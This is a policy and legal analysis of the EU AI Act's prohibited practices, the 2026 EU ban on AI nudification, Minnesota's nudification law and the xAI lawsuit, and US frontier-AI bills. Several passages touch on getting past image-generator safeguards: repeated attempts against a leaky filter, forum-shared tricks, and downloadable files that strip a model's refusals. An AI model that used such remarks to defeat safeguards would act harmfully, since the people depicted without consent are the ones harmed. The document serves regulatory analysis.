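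Item (a) does not require intent to cause harm. In one of the Commission's examples, a wellbeing chatbot encourages some users to exercise excessively without rest or water, and a heart attack is a foreseeable result. The provider did not intend the harm, but it breaches item (a) if it took no suitable steps to prevent it. This requirement is close to the duty of "due care", Hart's example of something that a specific rule cannot capture.

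Item (b) has the same harm test but protects only people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. A system that exploited a recent widower's grief would therefore probably be prohibited only if it fell under (a).

Item (c), on social scoring, has no threshold of significant harm. A person selected for an extra inspection because of a score has already received unfavourable treatment. It is harder to decide whether two settings are unrelated, or whether the treatment is disproportionate. Those decisions take the same kind of judgement as applying Montana's "reasonable and proper" speed rule.

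The European Commission gives, as a clear case of a prohibited practice, a town that withdraws benefits from residents partly because they return library books late or put rubbish out on the wrong day. An online shop may lawfully offer faster refunds to customers who rarely return goods. The Commission also considers it lawful for an authority to use records of people's behaviour in refugee camps to decide on resettlement, provided it follows migration law, because the records are relevant. Others may think that obedience in a camp is no more relevant to resettlement than late library books are to benefits.

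Item (e), on scraping faces, is much more concrete. An inspector doesn't have to measure harm, only to establish that somebody used an AI tool to collect images of faces, that the collection was untargeted, that the images came from the internet or security cameras, and that they went into a database usable for face recognition. Collecting pictures of one suspect, or of a defined group of trafficking victims, is targeted, so it falls outside the item. A company cannot get around the ban by scraping one group after another until it has everybody.

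Because item (e) is so precise, it does not cover voice samples, faces that a company collects to train a model that generates fictitious people, or a database that its owner completed before February 2025 and no longer expands. It would also prohibit a charity from scraping every face online, even to look for missing children.

The length of the Commission's guidance on each item gives a rough idea of how much explanation it needs.

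| Practice | Pages of guidance | Main question left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and exploitation (a, b) | 32 | Is the harm significant, and was it foreseeable? |
| Social scoring (c) | 14 | Are the settings unrelated, or the treatment disproportionate? |
| Crime prediction (d) | 13 | Does the prediction rest solely on a profile? |
| Face scraping (e) | 3 | Was the collection untargeted? |
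| Emotion recognition (f) | 10 | Whose emotions, and for what purpose? |
| Biometric sorting (g) | 5 | Does the system infer one of the named traits? |
| Live identification (h) | 40 | Is the use strictly necessary for a permitted purpose? |

About three-quarters of the pages on live identification cover the exceptions and the approval procedure, which are complicated but fairly definite, so the number of pages doesn't necessarily mean the rules are vague.

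### Employees and customers

According to the European Commission, item (f) prohibits a customer service centre from using voice recognition to track its staff's anger, but not its customers' anger. Likewise, a supermarket may use cameras to spot a customer who seems about to commit a robbery, but not to check whether its cashiers are happy.

The prohibition on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools exists because employers have power over employees, and schools over students. Customers are presumably freer to go elsewhere, so the Act treats emotion recognition used on them as high-risk instead of prohibiting it, and requires the deployer to inform them.

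A system meant for customers may also pick up employees. The Commission expects deployers to prevent this, but accepts that they cannot always do so. For example, a camera used to detect aggressive spectators at a football stadium will sometimes capture security guards. The Commission considers such a system lawful because its main purpose is not to assess employees, though the deployer must make sure that the system does not harm them.

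Two of the Commission's refinements do not appear in item (f). The Commission allows a call centre to use the software on its own staff for personal training, if the results are not shared with human resources managers and cannot affect anybody's promotion, but the item makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons. The Commission also limits the item to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as voices, faces and typing rhythms, based on the Act's separate definition of emotion recognition systems.

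Article 5's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace also covers job applicants, according to the Commission, so software that scores their voices for enthusiasm is illegal. The ban does not cover the same test run on a written transcript, because text is not biometric data.

Article 5 would probably not cover the employer whose software marks down foreign accents. The ban on inferring emotions does not apply because an accent is not an emotion, and item (g) applies only if the software infers race or another named trait. Item (c) requires scoring "over a certain period of time", which a single interview would hardly satisfy. Apart from discrimination law, the applicants would have to rely on the high-risk rules for recruitment.

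### Profiles and facts

Item (d) bans predicting that a person will commit a crime only when the prediction is based "solely" on profiling or on assessing personality traits and characteristics. In the Commission's example of an illegal system, the police try to identify future terrorists from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. In a lawful example, the police already suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because both have discussed buying weapons in dark web chat groups. An AI system then combines records of the suspects' cars with data on where crimes occur, to help officers assess the facts they already have.

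Many real systems probably fall between these examples. Suppose a police force adds one field to the terrorism system, recording whether an officer has ever stopped the person. The prediction is no longer based only on personal traits, but a stop is not necessarily evidence of a crime. The Commission requires any additional element to be "real, substantial and meaningful". This rules out a token addition but does not specify how much the prediction must depend on the facts.

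One of the Commission's examples is hard to classify. A judge deciding whether to detain a suspect before trial consults a risk tool trained on the criminal histories of people in similar cases, and on factors such as age group, income and employment status. The Commission treats this as lawful because the judge must still find valid grounds for detention. But the tool's output looks much like a profile, and a judge who usually follows it could turn the human assessment into a formality.

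Other limits are easier to apply. The item does not cover a system that forecasts burglaries by district, but it may apply if the police add the district's score to a resident's profile. The item covers only criminal offences. A tax authority that used dual nationality and number of children to predict criminal tax fraud would normally breach it, but might avoid a breach by predicting administrative irregularities instead.

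The authority could then still breach the ban on social scoring, since the number of children a taxpayer has may be unrelated to whether their tax return is honest. Similarly, a company that exploits its customers' emotions is outside (f) but may fall under (a) or (b). The vague items thus serve as limited general standards that can cover conduct the precise ones miss, which makes the list harder to evade but also less certain.

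### What the guidelines do for clarity

Article 5's eight prohibitions fill a page or two, and the guidelines on them fill 135. Many of those pages contain examples, and a company whose product matches an example will learn more from it than from Article 5. But the guidelines came out on 4 February 2025, two days after the prohibitions took effect. Versions in all the EU's official languages followed on 29 July, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

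The guidelines are also not binding. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union. A company could therefore follow an example in the guidelines and still lose in court, although a Commission official told reporters that the ambition was "to provide legal certainty" (BusinessWorld, *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*). Both the Commission and the Bundesnetzagentur insist on a case-by-case assessment, which is how the law applies a standard.

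The Commission issued its guidance before anyone could impose a fine, as in the arrangement Hart described. But only the Court of Justice can settle what the prohibitions mean, and it has not yet ruled.

The Commission's advice on interpretation is not entirely consistent. Because the fines are so high, it wants authorities to read the prohibitions narrowly, much as Article 22 of the Rome Statute requires for crimes. But it reads "emotions" and "workplace" in (f) broadly and the medical exception narrowly, and both readings widen the ban. A company facing a fine under (f) would cite the general advice, and the regulator would cite the advice on (f).

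The list confines the uncertainty to eight subjects. A company that makes menu-translation software can see in a few minutes that none of the items is likely to concern it, whereas under a ban on unreasonable harm it might want a lawyer's opinion. A company that makes companion chatbots gains much less from the list, because items (a) and (b) require it to predict how a regulator will judge harm.

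### Too vague or too narrow

A company that misreads a vague term in Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. A business could reasonably object that it should know what "significant" means before facing a penalty of that size. Such a heavy fine might also fall under Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

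The court in *Cantoni* accepted some vagueness in rules for businesses, which partly answers the objection. Courts also have some experience with similar terms, because EU consumer law already covers practices that materially distort people's behaviour. If the Act named each manipulative technique, a company could switch to one it didn't name. These replies are convincing for a chatbot that encourages suicide, but less so for an app that people merely find hard to put down, because the harm is gradual and has several causes.

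Other critics want more prohibitions. Slightly more than a tenth of the 547 respondents to the European Commission's 2025 consultation proposed additions, such as bans on emotion recognition in migration, cloned voices in consumer products and AI-generated personas in political messages. The Commission reported that a significant number of respondents considered the list sufficient, but that number included everyone who did not comment on the question, so actual support for the list is hard to judge.

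The Commission replied that it had no empirical evidence that the high-risk rules were inadequate for migration, and it kept the matter under review. Those rules had not yet begun to apply, so such evidence could hardly have existed. The critics' case on migration is plausible, because a person seeking entry at a border has no more power than an employee.

Item (h) is also narrow, covering only live identification for law enforcement. A shopping centre does not breach it by using live face recognition to find shoplifters, unless the police have entrusted the centre with the task. In one example from the European Commission, the police identify the organiser of a street protest by comparing recorded camera footage with photographs on social media. This is outside Article 5 because the identification is not live, although the Commission doubts that it would satisfy data protection law, since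 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in a similar case. The Act as a whole exempts military and national security uses.

The Commission's main answer to such criticism is that other laws, including the Act's own high-risk rules, deal with most of what Article 5 omits. The Commission is right that the list was never meant to cover every harmful use. But police who want to identify the protester afterwards must ask whether doing so is "strictly necessary" under data protection law, so in that case the omission leaves them with a standard instead of a fairly clear ban.

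### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, 22 months after the prohibitions took effect, no fine or formal investigation under Article 5 appears to have become public. No national court is known to have asked the Court of Justice to interpret the article.

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce EU product safety law, are mainly responsible for enforcing the prohibitions, and anybody who suspects a violation can complain to them. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate these authorities. In May 2026 the European Commission wrote that designation was still under way, but it did not say how many of the 27 member states had a working authority.

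The Commission also gave August 2025 as the start of enforcement in its guidelines, but August 2026 in its review. The dates may differ because the provisions on fines apply from the earlier one and the authorities' surveillance powers from the later one. If so, the authorities have had those powers for only four months.

This is enough to explain the absence of fines, so that absence is not evidence of whether the list is clear or vague. Companies may also have complied, for example by removing a feature that tracks employees' moods, which would leave no violation to report. Such compliance would count in the list's favour, but there is no good measure of how often it has happened.

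It is less likely that the practices hardly exist. For its review, the Commission examined 3,791 reported AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. It selected around 30 percent for closer analysis, and about two-thirds of those either fell within Article 5 or were relevant enough to assess for inclusion. That gives

3,791 × 0.30 × 2/3 ≈ 760 incidents.

This is not a count of violations, because the incidents came from all over the world, many happened before the prohibitions took effect, and some concerned practices that the list does not cover. But they included live biometric identification and emotion recognition at work.

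Regulators may sometimes prefer to enforce a law other than the AI Act. The European Commission considers untargeted scraping of facial images unlawful under data protection rules in any case, so a data protection authority can act against it without invoking Article 5. Some of the most likely offenders may also never be fined. Social scoring, crime prediction and live identification are largely matters for governments and police, and each member state decides whether regulators can fine its public bodies. The maximum fine for the EU's own institutions is €1.5 million. In the Commission's view, however, people affected by a prohibited practice can ask a national court for an injunction without waiting for a regulator.

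The Act's first prominent enforcement test concerned rules other than Article 5. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). By October those powers had been in force for about two months, and Euronews reported on their possible use in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). One episode proves little, but the Commission, as a single regulator with powers already in force, may be able to act sooner than 27 countries that are still appointing their regulators.

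Official figures on Article 5 may take some time, because the Commission does not have to report on national fines or the authorities' funding and staff until 2 August 2028.

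## The ban on AI nudification, added to the EU list in 2026

The eight original prohibitions in Article 5 did not cover nudification, the use of AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic picture of them naked. EU lawmakers added it to the list in 2026, along with the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material. The dates of the amendment's stages give a rough measure of how long it takes to fill a gap in a closed list.

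### A harm that the list had missed

Nudification was already popular when the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024. RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, told Minnesota legislators that sixteen nudification websites had received 200 million visits in the first half of that year. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites this figure in a court brief, *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which also recounts the testimony of Jessica Guistolise. She learned in June 2024 that a man she had trusted for over twenty years had used a family photograph to make pornographic images and videos of her. He had done the same to more than 80 other women.

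EU lawmakers could therefore have foreseen the harm. The preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), instead cites "technological and societal developments" since the AI Act's adoption. This explanation is only partly convincing, because nudification had become much easier but was not new.

Around the turn of 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI gave users of the social network X a tool for editing pictures with its chatbot, Grok, and posting the results with one click. According to an estimate quoted in the Minnesota brief, the tool produced about 3 million photorealistic sexualised images in its first eleven days, or 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate is worldwide and covers sexualised images of every kind, which may include images of invented people and of people in underwear, so it does not show how many an EU ban on nudification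 would have covered.

xAI has since told an American court that Grok's image tool has "rigorous protections" against such pictures. It has also begun to sue users whom it accuses of evading them, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

### How long the repair took

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to the AI Act, known as the omnibus, mainly to simplify the Act and postpone some of its duties. The proposal did not include a ban on nudification. Spain suggested one in the Council, and Greens/EFA's *AI ‘nudifier ban’ will protect women and children in EU* (2026) credits the political group's own amendment for the ban in Parliament's version. Michael McNamara, who led Parliament's work on the omnibus, also claims some of the credit in Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’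 apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*.

Members of Parliament were divided over an explicit ban even as anger about Grok grew, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) records the governments' views in late February 2026. Belgium supported the aim of Spain's proposal but did not want it to delay the omnibus. Ireland was also in favour, and asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. Slovenia supported Spain too, but warned against duplicating existing EU laws on such material.

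Finland's objection to the ban concerned its timing rather than whether nudification deserved one. It argued that new prohibitions would complicate the negotiations and make the law less predictable. The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026 unless the omnibus postponed them first, and Finland wanted companies to know well before then whether it would.

| Step | Date | Months after Article 5 took effect (rounded) |
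|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the omnibus without the ban | November 2025 | 9 |
| Grok's image-editing tool spreads on X | Turn of 2026 | 11 |
| Governments comment on Spain's proposal | Late February 2026 | 13 |
| Parliament votes on its negotiating position | 26 March 2026 | 14 |
| Parliament and Council negotiators reach a deal | 7 May 2026 | 15 |
| Parliament approves the deal | 16 June 2026 | 16 |
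| Parliament and Council adopt the regulation | 8 July 2026 | 17 |
| The ban applies | 2 December 2026 | 22 |

The ban applied 11 months after the Grok episode and 22 months after Article 5 took effect. The 22-month figure is fairer to the victims, since the websites were busy throughout, but the 11-month figure better measures how fast the legislature can act after a scandal. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) gives the date of the deal, which came about four months after the Grok episode and almost seven months before the ban applied. The EU published the final text on 24 July, so companies had a little over four months to adapt their products.

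Eleven months is probably close to the fastest the EU can act. The legislature was already considering a suitable bill, and the August deadline gave every government a reason to finish. A separate bill would have had neither advantage. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

Finland's worry about notice turned out to be reasonable. The omnibus came into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied, though disputes over other parts of the package may have caused the delay. Parliament had approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Members had to accept or reject the whole package, so the vote does not measure support for the ban.

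The bill that introduced the ban also delayed other safeguards. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which introduces a joint analysis by several campaign groups, accepts that the harms of nudification are real and severe. It objects to the delays, and to putting new prohibitions in a supposedly technical bill when the AI Act has its own procedure for reviewing Article 5. That procedure was no real alternative, since the Commission delivered its first review only in May 2026, the month of the deal. But the complaint about delay is fair, because the omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for recruitment by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. Job applicants whom an employer's software marks down for their accents must wait until then for those rules to apply.

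### What other laws could do meanwhile

The gap in Article 5 mattered because other laws had not stopped nudification. According to Euronews (2026), no single EU law specifically prohibited it before the ban, but laws on data protection, image rights, privacy and platform liability all applied to parts of it. McNamara told the broadcaster that there had been "a big lack of legal certainty".

Criminal law protected children most clearly. An EU directive of 2011 already required member states to punish the production and distribution of child sexual abuse material. Protection for adults varied by country. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires governments to criminalise making and then publishing sexual deepfakes when this is likely to cause serious harm, but they have until June 2027 to comply. Prosecution also requires a suspect, and RAINN told Minnesota's legislators that more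 than half of victims do not know who targeted them.

A recognisable photograph is personal data, so a business that nudifies one without consent will usually break EU data protection law. But that law exempts purely personal activity, which would cover some of the people who make such pictures for themselves. Victims could also sue under national laws on privacy and the use of their image, which the omnibus leaves in place. In the United States, five children have brought a class action against xAI, and the Minnesota brief reports that SpaceX set aside over half a billion dollars for possible losses in this and other cases. General law can evidently worry a large company, but a victim first has to find a lawyer and a defendant who can pay damages.

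The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms and search engines, including X, to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Stanciuc reported that on the day the nudification ban took effect, the Commission used this law to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how nudification apps reach users through their services. The Commission did not need the new ban to ask this and could have done so earlier. But the Digital Services Act deals mainly with how content spreads, and it places far lighter duties on a small website that makes an image and sends it straight to a customer.

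For images of adults, the gap in the law mostly concerned the tools used to make them. A regulator could pursue a person who published an image, or a platform that handled it badly, but had no clear ground for taking a nudification app off the market. Slovenia's warning about duplication is more persuasive for child abuse material, which was already illegal. Even there, the amendment adds duties for companies whose tools can produce it.

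Nobody seems to have measured how many images an earlier ban would have prevented. It might have prevented few during Grok's first eleven days, because an investigation takes longer than that, and a general standard would have had the same problem. Either would have helped by deterring xAI before the launch or by stopping the websites that had been operating for years.

### What the new items prohibit

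The amendment adds two items to Article 5. Item (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. Item (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, for which consent is irrelevant.

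Read alone, these items might prohibit almost any capable image generator. A further paragraph therefore limits them to three situations:

- A provider sells or launches a system whose intended purpose is to make such material.
- A provider sells or launches another system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes such material without significant technical modification, and that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.
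- A deployer uses any system for the purpose of making such material.

The recitals, the numbered paragraphs of the preamble, explain the ban's limits. "Intimate parts" include the genitals, pubic area and anus, as well as exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. A picture can be realistic even if its setting is absurd, so the ban can cover a fake nude of a politician on the moon. It does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, or nudes of people who do not exist. A clothes shop may let customers try on outfits virtually if the pictures expose no intimate parts. A doctor may use AI on intimate images of an unconscious patient in an emergency.

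Item (ba) also allows edits to an existing intimate picture that do not increase the exposure or change the nature of the sexual activity, such as brightening the picture or adding a heading. Publishing the result without consent may well be illegal under other laws.

Companies need to test their safeguards by trying to make the system produce banned material. For item (ba), testers can use photographs of colleagues who have consented. Nobody can consent to child abuse material, so the recitals refer to defences in national law that can cover police work and safety testing. A company that tests in several countries has to check that the defence exists in each.

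The ban on use applies only to deployers, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional reasons. The amendment did not change that definition, although Stanciuc wrote that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for nudification. If the man who targeted Guistolise had lived in the EU, he would probably not have breached Article 5, but the operator of the website that made the pictures would have.

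The first and third situations depend on purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, and the purpose of a nudification product is often easy to prove. RAINN quoted an advertising slogan for one such product, "Undress Any Girl You Want", which would be almost enough by itself for an inspector to establish what the system is for.

The second situation is an open standard inside a closed list. An official must decide what was foreseeable, how often a result has to recur before it counts as reproducible, which modifications are significant, and whether the safeguards were good enough. The vagueness in item (a), on manipulation, is different because there the official must decide whether the harm was significant, while the new items assume the harm and require a judgement about the precautions.

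Recital 12 partly explains "reasonable and adequate". Measures must be reasonable for the particular system, and they are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Examples include removing sexual images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output, detecting abusive accounts and acting on complaints. According to recital 11, the amendment was meant partly to clarify the obligations of providers and deployers. It does that quite well for sellers of nudification apps, but less well for companies whose image generators have thousands of lawful uses.

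### A filter that sometimes fails

Suppose a company sells a general image editor with filters meant to block requests to undress people. Its testers submit 10,000 such requests using photographs of volunteers, and 30 produce a realistic nude, a failure rate of 0.3 percent.

The company does not intend the editor for this purpose, so the first situation does not apply. The failures are foreseeable because the company has just observed them, and nobody had to modify the software to cause them.

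Whether the failures are reproducible depends on how they are distributed. If 24 of the 30 came from one form of words that the testers tried 40 times, a user who knows those words will succeed in 60 percent of attempts. That is plainly reproducible. If instead the failures were scattered and no request worked twice, the company could call them accidents. But a user can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.3 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is

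1 − 0.997³⁰⁰ ≈ 59 percent.

If the company blocks an account after five attempts, the chance falls to

1 − 0.997⁵ ≈ 1.5 percent.

A limit on repeated attempts might therefore do more good than a slightly better filter, and a regulator should consider the safeguards together. The limit helps much less if a blocked user can open a new account in a minute.

The regulation gives no acceptable failure rate. This company's 30 failures in 10,000 requests would look good if comparable editors let through 300, but careless if they let through three. A filter that is adequate in January may be inadequate by December because competitors have improved theirs, even if the legislature amends nothing. This serves victims better than a list of required filters, which would soon be out of date, but it means the company has to follow what others do and keep records of its own tests.

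The wording also creates a difficulty, because the article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital accepts measures that sufficiently reduce its likelihood. With a million attempts a year, a failure rate of 0.3 percent would produce 3,000 images. The company would rely on the recital, and a regulator could answer that this many images shows the safeguards are not reliable. Recitals help courts interpret an article but cannot override it, so relying on the recital would be risky.

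The company's conduct after launch also counts, because its safeguards must correct misuse that it observes or that somebody reports. If a user reports a prompt that gets past the filter, blocking it within a week gives the company a good defence. Leaving it working for three months weakens that defence, even if the filter was excellent at launch.

The Commission would make this assessment for a tool like Grok, which is built into a very large platform. The omnibus gives the Commission that power in place of the national authorities, many of which may still be getting organised. The Commission would normally start with the platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act.

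### Who answers for circumvention

While the EU was still negotiating, AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation based in Berlin and Zurich, asked who would be liable when a user defeats the safeguards. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, supported the ban but argued that no provider can guarantee its filters, because users discuss new ways around them in online forums. They wanted liability only for providers without adequate safeguards, and thought the law should not cover systems that could be misused only with considerable effort. They also argued that anyone who strips the safeguards from a model and builds a new product on it should be responsible for that product.

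The final text mostly takes the same position. A provider with reasonable and adequate safeguards does not breach Article 5 merely because a user got past them. The safeguards must account for foreseeable circumvention, but only if it needs no significant technical modification. The provider must therefore guard against a trick that users copy from a forum and paste into the editor, at least once the provider could have known of it. A person who retrains a downloaded model to produce nudes, and sells the result for that purpose, is the provider of a prohibited system.

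"Considerable effort" and "significant technical modification" are different tests, though. A user might spend a weekend finding words that defeat a filter, without modifying anything. Another might remove the model's refusals by downloading a small file that somebody else has made and installing it in five minutes. This takes far less effort, but it involves a technical change. It is unclear whether a five-minute change is "significant", and many users of open models could make one.

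Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann were especially concerned about open-source developers, who publish models for anyone to download. These developers cannot block an account or repair a copy on someone else's computer. Under Recital 12, corrective measures need only be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and the recital mentions open-source releases by name. Oddly, the developers with the least control over misuse may therefore have the lightest duty to correct it. A stricter duty might have made it too risky to publish open image models, and according to the recital, the ban is not meant to prevent providers from developing such capabilities.

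AlgorithmWatch had proposed that any app for editing pictures, video or recordings of real people should have to obtain their consent, with exceptions for art and satire. The lawmakers did not go that far, and the recital expects a way of collecting and proving consent only for systems intended to make intimate material. Requiring consent for every edit would have protected more people, but it would also have affected someone who only wanted to remove a stranger from a holiday photograph.

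### Minnesota's shorter rule

Minnesota acted faster than the EU. A state House committee heard its nudification bill on 19 February 2026, the governor signed it on 7 May, and it took effect on 1 August. Only one legislator in either chamber voted against it. The law prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting people use nudification tools. Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

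The ban defines "nudify" as altering or generating an image or video to show an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The result must also be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to that individual. The definition does not mention consent or whether the company had good safeguards.

This makes the law easier to apply than the EU's second situation, because an inspector can compare two pictures without studying how other companies design their filters. Minnesota's law also covers more conduct that is harmless. It takes its definition of "intimate part" from the state's laws on sexual offences, where the term includes the inner thigh. Read literally, Minnesota's ban could apply to a shop whose app shows a customer in a swimsuit, even at the customer's request. The EU's recital specifically protects such apps.

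xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, calling it an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists overbreadth and discrimination by content as the company's legal theories, but not vagueness. Montana's drivers had complained that they could not tell what their speed law prohibited, whereas xAI's complaint is that Minnesota's law prohibits too much. The company also argues that it could be liable for what users create even when it has safeguards in place, and that the law can reach some consensual images, as reported in eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*.

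The point about safeguards matters a good deal in money. If the image editor's 3,000 failures all happened in Minnesota, and a court treated each as a violation with the maximum penalty, the company would owe

3,000 × $500,000 = $1.5 billion.

Under the EU rule, the company would owe nothing if its safeguards were reasonable and adequate. A Minnesota court might well impose far less than the maximum, but a company deciding whether to offer the tool has to consider the worst case.

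Minnesota's attorney general replied that the law regulates what a tool can do, not what anybody expresses with it. On this view, selling a nudification tool is no more speech than selling lock picks to people who want to break into a bookshop. The attorney general also argued that xAI cannot speak for users who want to make such pictures, since it forbids them to do so and has sued some of them. Because xAI attacks the whole law instead of one application, it has to show that the unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with the legitimate ones. xAI accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping the distribution of fake nudes of real people without their consent.

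The last argument seems the strongest, because most uses of nudification tools are probably neither consensual nor harmless. The comparison with lock picks is weaker, because the law defines the forbidden tool by what its pictures show. The state also pointed out that a court must consider any narrower reading that state courts or the enforcing agency have proposed. Such a reading could remove the swimsuit problem without an amendment, as the Supreme Court did when it narrowed the "honest services" offence, but businesses would not learn of it from the statute.

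No court has yet ruled on these arguments. On 4 September the district judge, Donovan Frank, refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He also found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). On 2 October a federal appeals court suspended the law while xAI appeals. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it is weak evidence that the law is unconstitutional.

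The law had an effect in the two months before its suspension. Grok's image tools had already changed for users in Minnesota by the time Frank considered xAI's request, eWeek reported.

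## American laws: open standards and the Texas list

Minnesota's ban covers one kind of tool. Lawmakers in California and New York tried to ban the release of any powerful AI model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of disaster, but neither ban took effect. Colorado required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI, while Texas prohibited only AI systems intended to discriminate.

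### Unreasonable risk in California and New York

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer could not release such a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The developer also had to take reasonable care to prevent such risks.

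The bill defined critical harm with a list and a residual clause. The list covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered casualties or damage on that scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The residual clause added other grave harms to public safety "of comparable severity".

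New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage. The harm had to come from one of the same four kinds of weapon, or from a model that committed the equivalent of a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention. The act had no residual clause.

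Suppose a criminal gang follows a model's precise instructions and shuts down a city's power grid, causing $700 million of damage but no deaths. SB 1047 would have counted this as a critical harm, but the RAISE Act would not. Even if the damage reached $2 billion, the RAISE Act might not count it, because people carried out the attack.

The lists settled which disasters counted but not how much risk of one was too much. A court could have borrowed a method from negligence law, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that does $10 billion of damage, the expected harm is

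$10 billion ÷ 10,000 = $1 million a year.

A safeguard that halves the risk is then worth $500,000 a year, so a developer could reasonably refuse to spend $5 million on it. If the chance is 1 in 100, the same safeguard is worth $50 million a year, and refusing looks reckless. Two competent experts' estimates of the chance for a new model could easily differ by a factor of 100, so the developers' complaint about uncertainty is hard to dismiss.

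Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that developers cannot predict every possible use of their models. Wiener amended the bill that month to replace a duty of "reasonable assurance" with one of "reasonable care", which does not require developers to predict every use. His office defended the new standard as having centuries of court decisions behind it, but those decisions concern carts, surgeons and factories, and a developer could not have learned much from them about testing a language model.

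Supporters of flexible standards also argue that detailed safety rules would soon be out of date. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes independent checks on AI developers, made this argument in support of a later federal bill. He said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that trying to write perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work".

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He did not veto it because "unreasonable risk" was too vague, and the size and cost limits he criticized were among the most precise parts of the bill. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), later bills in California and New York moved away from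 SB 1047's most controversial provisions, such as liability for developers.

New York's prohibition did not survive either. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace the whole bill with a nearly verbatim copy of a newer California law, SB 53. Legislators won back some stronger provisions, but the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* confirms that negotiators removed the ban on models posing an unreasonable risk. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

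### What SB 53 requires instead

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing "catastrophic risk" and to report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who warn of such risks. It does not prohibit the release of a dangerous model. The law defines catastrophic risk with a closed list of things a model might do: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight; or escape its developer's or user's control. To count as catastrophic, the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

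New York's version is stricter in some respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, while California generally allows 15 days from discovery, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). California shortens this to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death. New York is also using fees from developers to set up an office to enforce its law, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

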